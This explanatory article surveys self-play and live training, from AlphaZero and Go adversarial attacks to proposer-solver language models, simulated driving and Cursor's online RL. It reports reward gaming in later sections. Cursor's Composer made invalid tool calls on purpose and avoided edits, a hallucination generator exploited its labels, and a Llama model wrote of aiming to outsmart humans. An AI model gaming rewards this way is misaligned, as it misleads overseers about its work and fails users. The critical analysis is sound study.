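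The chess comparison is unfair to AlphaZero. Stockfish plays far better than any human, so AlphaZero would have needed fewer games to match a human expert. Human experts also have advantages that AlphaZero lacked. They learn from coaches and other people's games, and they already know how to plan and reason before they see a chessboard.

Machines also need far more experience than children to learn language. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most 30–40 million words by age three. Developers routinely train language models on trillions of words, at least 25,000 times as many.

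Frank analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 young children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If κ is 1, each extra hour of listening counts as much as the one before. The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, which means they get better at learning words as they go. With κ at 10.6, a child who gets 10% older has 2.7 times the odds of saying a given word, compared with 1.1 times if κ were 1. Small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values around 1, so they didn't show this improvement.

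The result depends on how well a statistical model fits parents' reports, so it doesn't identify the cause. Children's brains also mature during these years. The language models used GPT-2, a design from 2019. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that Frank himself calls GPT-2 "a nonsense generator" when it has only 30 million words to learn from.

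In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) at Princeton got a more encouraging result with a similar amount of data. They recorded speech in the homes of eight children and trained a separate model on each child's recordings, which contained between 6 and 27 million words. Each model started with no knowledge of language and received the speech day by day in its original order. The models learned to pick out thousands of words at close to the children's pace.

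Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, a Russian news report, that the first version of the model had learned no words by its simulated second birthday. It succeeded only after the researchers had it review some of the speech from recent days at the end of each day. Repetition was essential because a child's recordings are limited and the sounds of English stay the same. It had little value in Dota, where new games were plentiful and old ones soon went out of date.

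However, the Princeton models had a much easier task than the children. The researchers gave them clean synthetic speech generated from transcripts and adjusted three settings to match each child's pace. The models also recognise words only as patterns of sound, without their meanings. The experiment shows that the amount of speech a child hears can be enough for a model to find the words in it, but learning to talk involves much more than finding words.

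### What games make easy

AlphaZero has perfect knowledge of the rules, which it uses to work out the position after each move in its search, recognise the end of a game and score the result. Self-play can work without all of this knowledge. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns without predefined rules. MuZero builds its own model of how the game develops and uses it to search, but it still has to practise in the real game and find out who won.

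Fast simulated practice is harder to do without. If each of AlphaZero's 19 million hours of chess had taken an hour of robot time, the 96 robots in the fleet experiment would have needed about 23 years of round-the-clock practice.

OpenAI simplified Dota to make it manageable. The system supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts controlled some choices, such as the order in which heroes bought items. The system also received the state of the game as lists of numbers instead of images, because drawing every frame would have required many times more computing power for training.

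The skills didn't carry over between games either. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero from scratch for each game, reusing only the method, with nearly the same settings. The chess network couldn't have run on a Go board, because it takes an 8 × 8 board as input and has outputs for 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes a 19 × 19 board and has outputs for 362. So 5,000 years of chess practice didn't shorten the 34 hours of training for Go. The researchers didn't try to transfer skill between games, so the experiment doesn't prove that a network can't do it.

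### Weaknesses that survive self-play

A few days after the match with OG, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and excluding those, it won 99.0%.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a much more reliable way to beat Go programs. The researchers trained a program, called an adversary, to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateurs easily beat this kind of adversary, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes.

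The adversary usually wins with a cyclic attack, capturing a ring of KataGo's stones after KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is. Human experts learned the attack and could consistently beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already tried one of them, starting a small share of self-play games from positions that contain the attack. The resulting version never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, using only 8% of the computation that the defence had taken, its win rate rose to 92%. Another adversary won 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.

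They also had an adversary and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting. This attack was less effective when the defender searched for longer. For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks beat that too.

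Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and think self-play is a likely one. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side punishes the other's mistakes, and millions more games of the same kind may not expose them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare KataGo with an equally strong program that had learned some other way.

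An attacker also needs a lot of access and computing to find a new trick. The adversary that beat the final defender had unlimited use of that defender's network, and took about 500 days of processing on a single GPU to win 60% of games at a moderate level of search. But once someone has found the trick, others can copy it with very little effort. KataGo can therefore be much better than any human in ordinary games and still lose repeatedly to a player who knows the trick.

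### The research before the final run

AlphaZero's 9 hours of chess training cover only the final run. The program used a method that DeepMind had already developed for Go, and DeepMind published the result in December 2017, 21 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Plaat describes AlphaGo as the culmination of decades of work by many researchers.

OpenAI measured the difference between research and a final run more directly. After the match, the team trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of the code. This run, called Rerun, took two months and about 20% of OpenAI Five's computation. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the original, but Berner and colleagues say they could not have trained it without what they learned from the longer project. OpenAI had also been working on Dota before the ten-month run, and its earlier one-against-one agent played at a tournament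 in 2017.

Both the game and OpenAI's code kept changing during the ten months. The team modified the network more than twenty times without restarting training, a process it called surgery. It roughly estimated that starting again each time would have made the project take 40 months. The drawback was that the modified network levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

Surgery also let OpenAI Five adapt quickly to new rules. It switched to a new version of Dota eight days before it played OG, which would have been impossible if training had to start over. A developer with a working method can train a new chess program in hours or adapt an existing Dota program in about a week. For a new kind of task, the developer may first need years to find a method that works.

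## Experiments beyond games: self-play in language, mathematics and simulated driving

In chess, every game produces new positions to practise on, and the rules determine who won. Programming and mathematics don't produce their own tasks in this way, so a developer who wants to use self-play there needs a source of tasks and a way to check the answers. Usually a language model writes the tasks, and an ordinary program, such as a Python interpreter or a proof checker, verifies the answers. In driving, a simulator can do both.

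### How a model sets its own exercises

In the proposer-and-solver scheme, one role sets tasks and the other tries to solve them. A single model can play both roles if it gets different instructions for each. A typical round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes a task.
2. A program checks that the task makes sense and works out the right answer.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and a verifier marks each attempt.
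4. The solver earns a reward for each right answer. The proposer earns one if the solver got some attempts right and others wrong.
5. A reinforcement learning step adjusts the weights for both roles.

The proposer's reward serves the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in a game. As the solver improves, the proposer stops earning reward for old tasks because they have become too easy, so it has to find harder ones.

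Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a much-cited version of this. Every task comes from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might reverse a list and then drop the first item, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 1]. The solver gets one of three kinds of task:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Here [1, 2, 7] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3], so the verifier runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
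- In induction, it sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests this on other inputs, so a program that just lists the known answers fails.

Before accepting a task, the system runs the proposed program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on the two runs.

The proposer gets no reward for a task the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, its reward is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the solver's average success rate on the task. A task the solver gets right in two of eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.75, and one it gets right in six gives 0.25.

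R-Zero, another system from 2025, instead trains separate models to propose and solve tasks, as *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) notes. It has no outside verifier and relies on signals from the models themselves, such as whether the solver's answers agree with one another. It also rewards the proposer most for tasks the solver gets right half the time, where a pass-or-fail result carries the most information. That reward isn't clearly better, though. When Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried it in Absolute Zero for *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, final accuracy fell by 2%.

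Zhao and colleagues tested their trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems, which they had not used for training.

| Starting model | Coding score, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after | Gain in overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 28.5, 31.6 | 3.4, 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2, 54.9 | 18.8, 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6, 61.6 | 23.9, 39.1 | 10.2 |
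| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0, 63.6 | 20.2, 43.0 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-weight coder model ended 1.8 points above the best comparable model that had trained on curated problems. Its lead came from coding. In mathematics it averaged 39.1, well below the 45.8 of a model that had trained on 484,000 curated problems in mathematics and coding. Still, it is striking that practice with small Python programs improved its mathematics at all, since similar models that had trained on human-made coding problems gained only 0.65 points there on average.

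### What the starting model contributes

"Zero data" describes only the practice. Every model in the table had already learned to write Python programs from a huge amount of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have managed without it.

Chae and colleagues tested whether self-play teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable. They let Absolute Zero models and the models they were trained from attempt each problem many times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The Absolute Zero models did better with few attempts, but the original models did slightly better with many, although that last difference wasn't statistically significant.

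Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. With 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once. Self-play that raises the success rate to one in two makes the model far more useful, but doesn't enable it to solve any problem it couldn't already solve with enough attempts.

Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that self-play can't reach solutions to which the starting model gives no probability. This rules out very little in practice, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability. Even a proof with a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as reachable, though nobody would ever find it by sampling. Their experiments are better evidence, but they cover only models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

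### Practice against a proof checker

In mathematics, the verifier can be unusually strict. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a persuasive but wrong proof gets no reward.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean. Its network suggested proof steps, a search explored them, and the system trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. It practised on millions of problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical writing. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth, for a combined score at silver-medal level. When AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem directly, it generated variations and practised on those. People first had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions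 took up to three days, while the human contestants had nine hours in total.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how long this sort of practice stays useful. They gave 3,323 problems to a 7-billion-weight model already trained extensively in Lean. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one as a stepping stone. The main run produced more than 6 billion tokens, which would take a person about 35 years to read without a break.

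The proposer began to write needlessly complicated theorems when its reward depended only on difficulty. Over 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives, such as "A or B or C". These were hard enough to earn a reward but didn't help with the unsolved problems. The researchers therefore added a third role, the Guide, in which a copy of the model scores each new theorem for relevance and simplicity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score, so a convoluted theorem earns little however hard it is.

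The researchers fitted a curve to the progress of the best ordinary reinforcement learning to estimate the level at which it would stop improving. With the Guide, the system passed that level in fewer than 80 rounds, and they estimate that its own limit is 7% higher. This is some evidence that self-play can find solutions that more practice on the original problems would miss.

After 200 rounds, the small model had also solved more of the problems than a model with 671 billion weights solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had attempted each problem 1,600 times, eight in each round.

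### Writing whole practice worlds

Answering standalone questions is poor preparation for work that takes many steps. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system in which the proposer instead writes a small interactive world, a Python program that keeps track of a situation, responds to each of the solver's actions and decides the reward. One simple example is a word-guessing game that gives feedback after every guess.

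The proposer also writes a hint for each world, and the solver plays both with and without it. Part of the proposer's reward is

(average score with the hint) − (average score without it).

In one example, a hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. A hint can't help if the solver already wins every time or if the world is impossible, so the difference is largest for worlds that the solver can't yet handle but could learn to. The rest of the reward favours worlds that the solver wins 40–60% of the time.

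Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 30 billion weights. In the main experiment, each model wrote up to 2,400 games and played them about 192,000 times in total. Average scores on eight outside tests rose by 5.2, 5.7 and 8.1 points. The largest model also scored 5.3 points higher than one trained on a fixed set of human-designed worlds.

Scores improved most on the tests that most resembled the practice. For the largest model, they rose by an average of 13 points on four sets of logic and reasoning puzzles, and by an average of 3 points across two mathematics competitions, a science exam and a coding test. The researchers chose the best checkpoint in their comparison by its score on these same eight tests, which may slightly inflate the results. In a separate run, the model wrote simulated office-style tools for itself, and its scores rose by 3.6 to 13.9 points, with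 larger gains on tests closer to the practice.

SPADE relies on human text throughout its training as well as at the start. Each time the proposer writes games, it draws on a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. When the researchers removed these documents, the average score dropped from 58.3 to 53.5, and at one point the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

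In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues started two models from random weights and used almost no human text. One model wrote tiny programs in a minimal programming language, and each program output a series of bytes. The other learned to predict each next byte, as a language model learns to predict the next token.

The researchers reward a program according to how closely its gradient lines up with the learner's recent change in weights. Roughly, this favours material that extends what the learner has already been able to learn. Programs that output random bytes get little reward, because the weight changes they produce don't add up to a consistent direction. Rewarding difficulty would work badly here, since random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be and contain nothing to learn.

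As the researchers spent more computation, the learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, none of which had been used to update its weights. It could also work out some simple rules, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input. The program writer discovered the Fibonacci sequence and several other mathematical patterns within 512 rounds. When the researchers drew 164 million programs at random, they found only one such pattern, the arithmetic sequence.

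The only human data were web text and DNA sequences, which the researchers used to choose settings such as the step size. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, about a thousandth as many as SPADE's largest. This kind of practice can teach them general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but no amount of it would teach them the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world must come from contact with that world.

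### Driving in a fast simulator

A simulator can score driving by detecting crashes and cars that leave the road. GigaFlow, which researchers at Apple introduced in 2025, fills simulated streets with many copies of one driving model, so each copy learns among equally skilled drivers. On a single machine with eight GPUs, it generated 42 years of driving per hour, a compression factor of about 370,000. The cars drove 1.6 billion km in less than ten days of training.

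The trained model beat earlier systems on three outside benchmarks. These included recorded real-world situations with human drivers, although the model had never trained on human driving. In a long simulated test, it drove more than 3 million km between incidents, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026).

For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in difficult settings such as San Francisco. These figures don't show that GigaFlow's model drives more safely than a person, because in the long test it drove among copies of itself, which behaved like the drivers it had trained with. The Go programs that lost to amateur tricks had also looked superhuman against opponents like themselves.

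The simulator also leaves out much of what makes real driving hard. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GigaFlow used only artificial maps and gave all its vehicles the same dynamics. *Pictura* (2026) points out that on-board sensors can rarely if ever supply the exact data each car received about its surroundings. A car that has learned only to maximise its reward may also behave in ways that people can't predict. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding cars for driving more like a model of human drivers.

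More realistic simulators are usually slower, and photorealistic ones produce too little experience for large-scale self-play. *Pictura* therefore proposes a simplified camera view that shows the shapes of cars and lanes without realistic detail. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains cars on simplified images that are fast to render.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes models trained with different software from GigaFlow's and some changes to the training. They didn't reach GigaFlow's performance. The researchers hope to put a car on the roads of Tartu, Estonia.

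### Why practice stops helping

Self-play on language tasks often improves a model quickly and then stalls. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with some small tests, describes two models that trained on their own answers to mathematics problems. The average score of the larger model, which has 7 billion weights, rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds added little or lowered it.

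One cause is that the proposer runs out of useful tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used eight GPUs to train a model with 4 billion weights on Python tasks like those in Absolute Zero. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by reviewing old tasks, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were fit to enter the training pool.

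A proposer's new tasks can also be less new than they look. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that a proposer may change the wording of its tasks but keep testing the same skills, or return to old tasks after a few rounds. Freezing the proposer is no better, since in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) this soon left the solver with little to learn.

The best-supported remedy is to bring in outside material. SPADE does this with documents, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's method. Yu and colleagues found that example tasks from a human-written collection more than doubled the variety of what a model proposed. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) propose a measure of diversity to keep the proposer from drifting towards pointless complexity. They also prove that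 the number of solved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well connected to one another, though the proof rests on simplified assumptions about what a trained prover can do.

Bad tasks harm training more than a shortage of good ones. Pu and colleagues tested this by removing the filter that rejects programs that crash or give inconsistent outputs. Before training, the model correctly predicted the output of 14% of test programs. Training with the filter raised this to between 67% and 71%, while training without it lowered accuracy to below 1%, whichever reward the researchers used.

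In some of these runs, the solver was rewarded when its 16 attempts at a task agreed, and it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. In other runs, the reward depended on the correct output, but the pool filled with programs that had no single correct output. With the filter, even the agreement reward brought accuracy to 67%, presumably because the most common answer to a clear question is usually right.

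A filter that lets some invalid programs through can do harm before the developer notices. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the invalid programs, the solver's reward during training began to diverge from its true accuracy, but the test score barely changed. When they let through 40%, accuracy on output prediction fell to 0.4%. An average over several kinds of test was still no worse than before training, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the drop.

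Most human work has no check as clear as running a program twice. Developers can use an AI judge for tasks like writing, but judges are easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues selected 150 cases that tested whether length, formatting or a confident tone would sway a judge's choice between answers. Without written criteria, nine models picked the better answer 36–54% of the time, which was no better than chance for most of them. With criteria, they picked it 64–84% of the time. Even then, a model that practises against such a judge for thousands of rounds has many chances to find the judge's remaining errors.

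In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect invented claims. A generator read a document, wrote a false claim about it, and was rewarded if the claim was hard for the detector to catch. But the generator learned to write true statements instead. The system labelled these as false, so when the detector correctly judged them true, it was marked wrong and the generator earned the reward.

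The researchers added a check that a claim either leaves out the known right answer or mentions names that aren't in the document. The generator then began refusing to answer or writing something meaningless, which also passed the check, so they added a penalty for that too. Each fix dealt with a trick they had already noticed. They could design these checks because they had questions with known answers and had first trained the detector on human-labelled examples.

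Verifiers that check only the final answer can also miss unwanted behaviour before it. During Absolute Zero training, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange passage is weak evidence of a lasting goal, but the Python verifier would still have rewarded a correct answer that followed it. Yu and colleagues propose research on regulating models' behaviour during self-play and on tracing the sources of their training data.

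### Work that still waits for the world

Even where a simulator makes practice fast, confirming the result can be slow. To be 95% confident that a new driving model crashes less than once per 800,000 km, a developer needs about 2.4 million km of real driving without a crash. GigaFlow could simulate that distance in about 20 minutes, but 100 test cars each driving 400 km a day would need 60 days. An important change to the model may mean starting the test again.

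The developer can shorten the wait by adding cars, just as the robot-fleet researchers got more practice per day by adding robots. Other delays can't be shortened this way. A medical trial that measures five-year survival takes five years no matter how many patients join, and planting more test fields doesn't make a crop grow faster. A simulator could skip the wait only if it already modeled the biology that the trial is meant to discover.

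Scientific research mixes fast and slow steps. A model can practise calculations or data analysis against a verifier, but an experiment still takes as long as the cells or materials require. Yu and colleagues add that the right standard for judging a discovery may become clear only after many experiments, so the reward can also arrive late.

Tasks that depend on people's reactions are slow for a different reason. A tutoring model can practise continuously with simulated pupils, but their behaviour is only another model's prediction of how pupils behave. The developer has to wait a month to find out whether real pupils still remember a lesson after that time. A product with millions of users can collect many such results at once, but each one still takes a month.

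## Systems in use: how quickly products learn from their users

A programmer accepts or ignores a suggested line of code within seconds, so a code editor gets feedback much sooner than a tutor does. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses these reactions to retrain its models several times a day. Its blog posts describe the whole loop, from a user's keystroke to a new checkpoint, and report results that the company measured itself.

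### A new checkpoint every two hours

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and can suggest it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the team wanted Tab to make a suggestion only if the programmer was reasonably likely to accept it.

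In a simplified version of the reward, Tab earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth showing, but not one with a 10% chance. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other parts of the code.

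Cursor combines users' reactions to all the copies of Tab into one update. This resembles data-parallel training, except that the users supply the data. Because users work at normal human speed, any compression of experience comes from the number of people using the editor at once.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. It handles 400 million requests a day, so each step can draw on 25 to 33 million. The data have to be fresh, as in OpenAI Five's training.

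The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but much narrower than learning to write better code.

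### Five hours from reaction to release

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands. It does most of its training in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so the company also trains Composer on real use. The news report *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates their post to 26 March 2026. Each cycle has five steps:

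1. People use the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond, usually within an hour of an edit.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch anything it now does much worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it through Auto, a setting that chooses a model for the user.

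The whole cycle takes about five hours. The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%.

These gains are small, and the post doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or the number of cycles behind them. They can't come from a single cycle, because if edits stayed in the code half the time and each five-hour cycle raised that rate by 2.28%, it would reach 100% in about a week. Cursor can correct the model every five hours, but the model takes longer than that to become markedly better.

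Composer's named releases involve far more training. Cursor built Composer 1.5 by using 20 times as much reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, which took more computation than the pretraining. For Composer 2, the company continued the pretraining and then did large-scale reinforcement learning, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor attributes the improvements in Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. Cursor seems to use live training to refine a model between these larger steps.

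The loop may also slow down as agents improve. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours. Users would then give feedback less often, but on a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

Online shopping has a similar daily loop. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and learns from which suggestions people click. In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates raised the click rate. A separate test found that the whole system increased orders by 10.31%, but this figure doesn't measure the value of updating daily.

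### How Composer gamed its reward

Live training gave Composer ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor originally threw out any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 from an attempt that is thrown out. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

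Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it didn't write. Its editing rate fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. A similar rule for Tab, a reward of 0 for doing nothing, had encouraged the restraint that Cursor wanted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live training than in a simulator, because real users want the job done and each trick in effect becomes a bug report. This check works only for problems users can see. A programmer will notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but may accept code with a security flaw that causes trouble months later. A system that collects its feedback within an hour would reward that code. Even with the clarifying questions, the post credits the company's monitoring, not user complaints, with catching the problem.

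### Why most models don't learn this way

Most leading models keep the same weights between releases. The Tab post contrasts Cursor's approach with that of most other providers, who release a new model every few months. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is reading saved notes, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) says that deployed models get new weights rarely, if at all. The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested eleven leading models in 17 set-ups, and all of them learned through saved information while their weights stayed fixed.

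Even if a company trains its next release on users' conversations, a correction a user makes today may take months to improve the model.

One reason to keep weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an older skill. Researchers described it in 1989, and it happens because many skills depend on the same weights. For example, a model might output *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, with both weights equal to 2. For inputs 1 and 1, it correctly outputs 4. A new example has inputs 1 and 0, and its right answer is also 4. Because the second input is 0, training on this example changes only the first weight, raising it to 4. The model now gets the new example right but outputs 6 for the old one.

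If the developer trains on both examples together, the weights settle at 4 and 0, which fit both. Developers of large models likewise mix old data with new. They can also leave the main weights alone and train a small adapter, but an article in Transformer reports that this works only for small changes. The article also says that to update a model, developers have to retrain it on everything it already knew. A reader objects that developers can continue training from an existing model, and Cursor's work on Composer 2 supports this objection.

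Google researchers have designed models that change some of their own weights during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay that expects such methods to reach leading models fairly soon, describes two of these designs, Titans and Hope. The largest versions they trained from scratch had 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading chatbot has. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the ideas behind Hope probably just make a model "forget a little bit less". Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, but in October 2026, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still concluded that agents can't reliably improve over long deployments.

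Privacy is another obstacle, because a model that trains on one customer's files may later reproduce parts of them for another. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments by the security company Irregular in which a coding agent retrained a model in ways that could store recoverable information in its weights. An operator could prevent leaks between customers by giving each one separate weights, but then the customers' copies couldn't learn from one another. Separate weights would also cost more to run, because operators save money by processing many users' requests together with one set.

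Frequent updates also make safety testing difficult. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi warning that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. If a thorough test takes two weeks, a five-hour loop can produce 67 new checkpoints before the test finishes. Cursor's automatic tests fit within the five hours, but they can catch only the problems they were designed to detect.

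One bad update can also reach every copy. A faulty Tab checkpoint could handle 33 million requests before its replacement was ready. People might even cause the fault on purpose. Transformer points out that malicious users could easily teach a chatbot to be racist if it learned from every conversation. The developer can reduce the damage by giving a new checkpoint to a few users first, which slows the loop, or by restoring the previous checkpoint, which also discards anything useful in the update.

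### Notes that other copies can read

Shared text can spread both useful lessons and cheats between agents without changing their weights. After a task, an agent writes a note about what it learned and saves it in a common store. When another copy gets a similar task, it searches the store and adds the note to its context, the text a model reads before it responds. Coding agents already load files of project instructions at the start of each session, and some can look up written "skills" when they need them.

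Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such a memory system, tested it on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each task, an agent had to serve a customer by following rules scattered across about 700 documents. The agent worked through the full set four times and wrote a lesson after each attempt at a task. In one version, it was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also saw the correct actions after a failure.

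Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also saw corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

Notes also worked across models that couldn't have exchanged weights. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read Claude's notes, and Claude in 31.4% when it read Mistral's. But Tablan and colleagues cite another study in which one model's notes made a different model perform worse than it did with no notes.

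The lessons mostly helped with tasks the agents had already seen. When an agent first attempted one of the later tasks, the store was already full of lessons from other tasks, but they made little difference. On first attempts, Claude solved 26 of the 97 tasks with the memory system and 22 without it. By the fourth attempt, it solved 48 with the system. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the lessons helped little on new tasks because the tasks had little in common. The same limit applies to the exchange of notes between models, because those notes came from the same 97 tasks. The results are good evidence that notes can help with recurring requests, but not that they make an agent better at a job in general.

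A note can take effect on the next task, but a developer who wants to know whether it helped may still have to wait. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a product's instructions after analyzing its conversations with users. Writing new versions takes about an hour and costs $66 on average. The A/B test then takes about 48 hours, because the developers want to see whether users return the next day. Even if the rewriting took no time, the cycle would be only about 2% shorter. Cursor's loop is faster, even though it changes weights, because it releases checkpoints after automatic tests instead of waiting for next-day user data.

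### Notes or weights?

In November, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four environments. They scored only the 16 attempts the model made at each task before learning from it. Unlike the banking test, this measured whether learning from earlier tasks helped with different ones later.

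One version of the agent kept records of successful attempts in its context. Another trained an adapter by reinforcement learning, and a third did both. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with records kept in the way that worked best overall.

| Environment | No learning | Weight updates | Records in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
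| Using office-style apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Putting records in context helped much more than updating the weights in three of the four environments. Using both gave the best average, but its lead of 2.2 points is small compared with the variation between runs.

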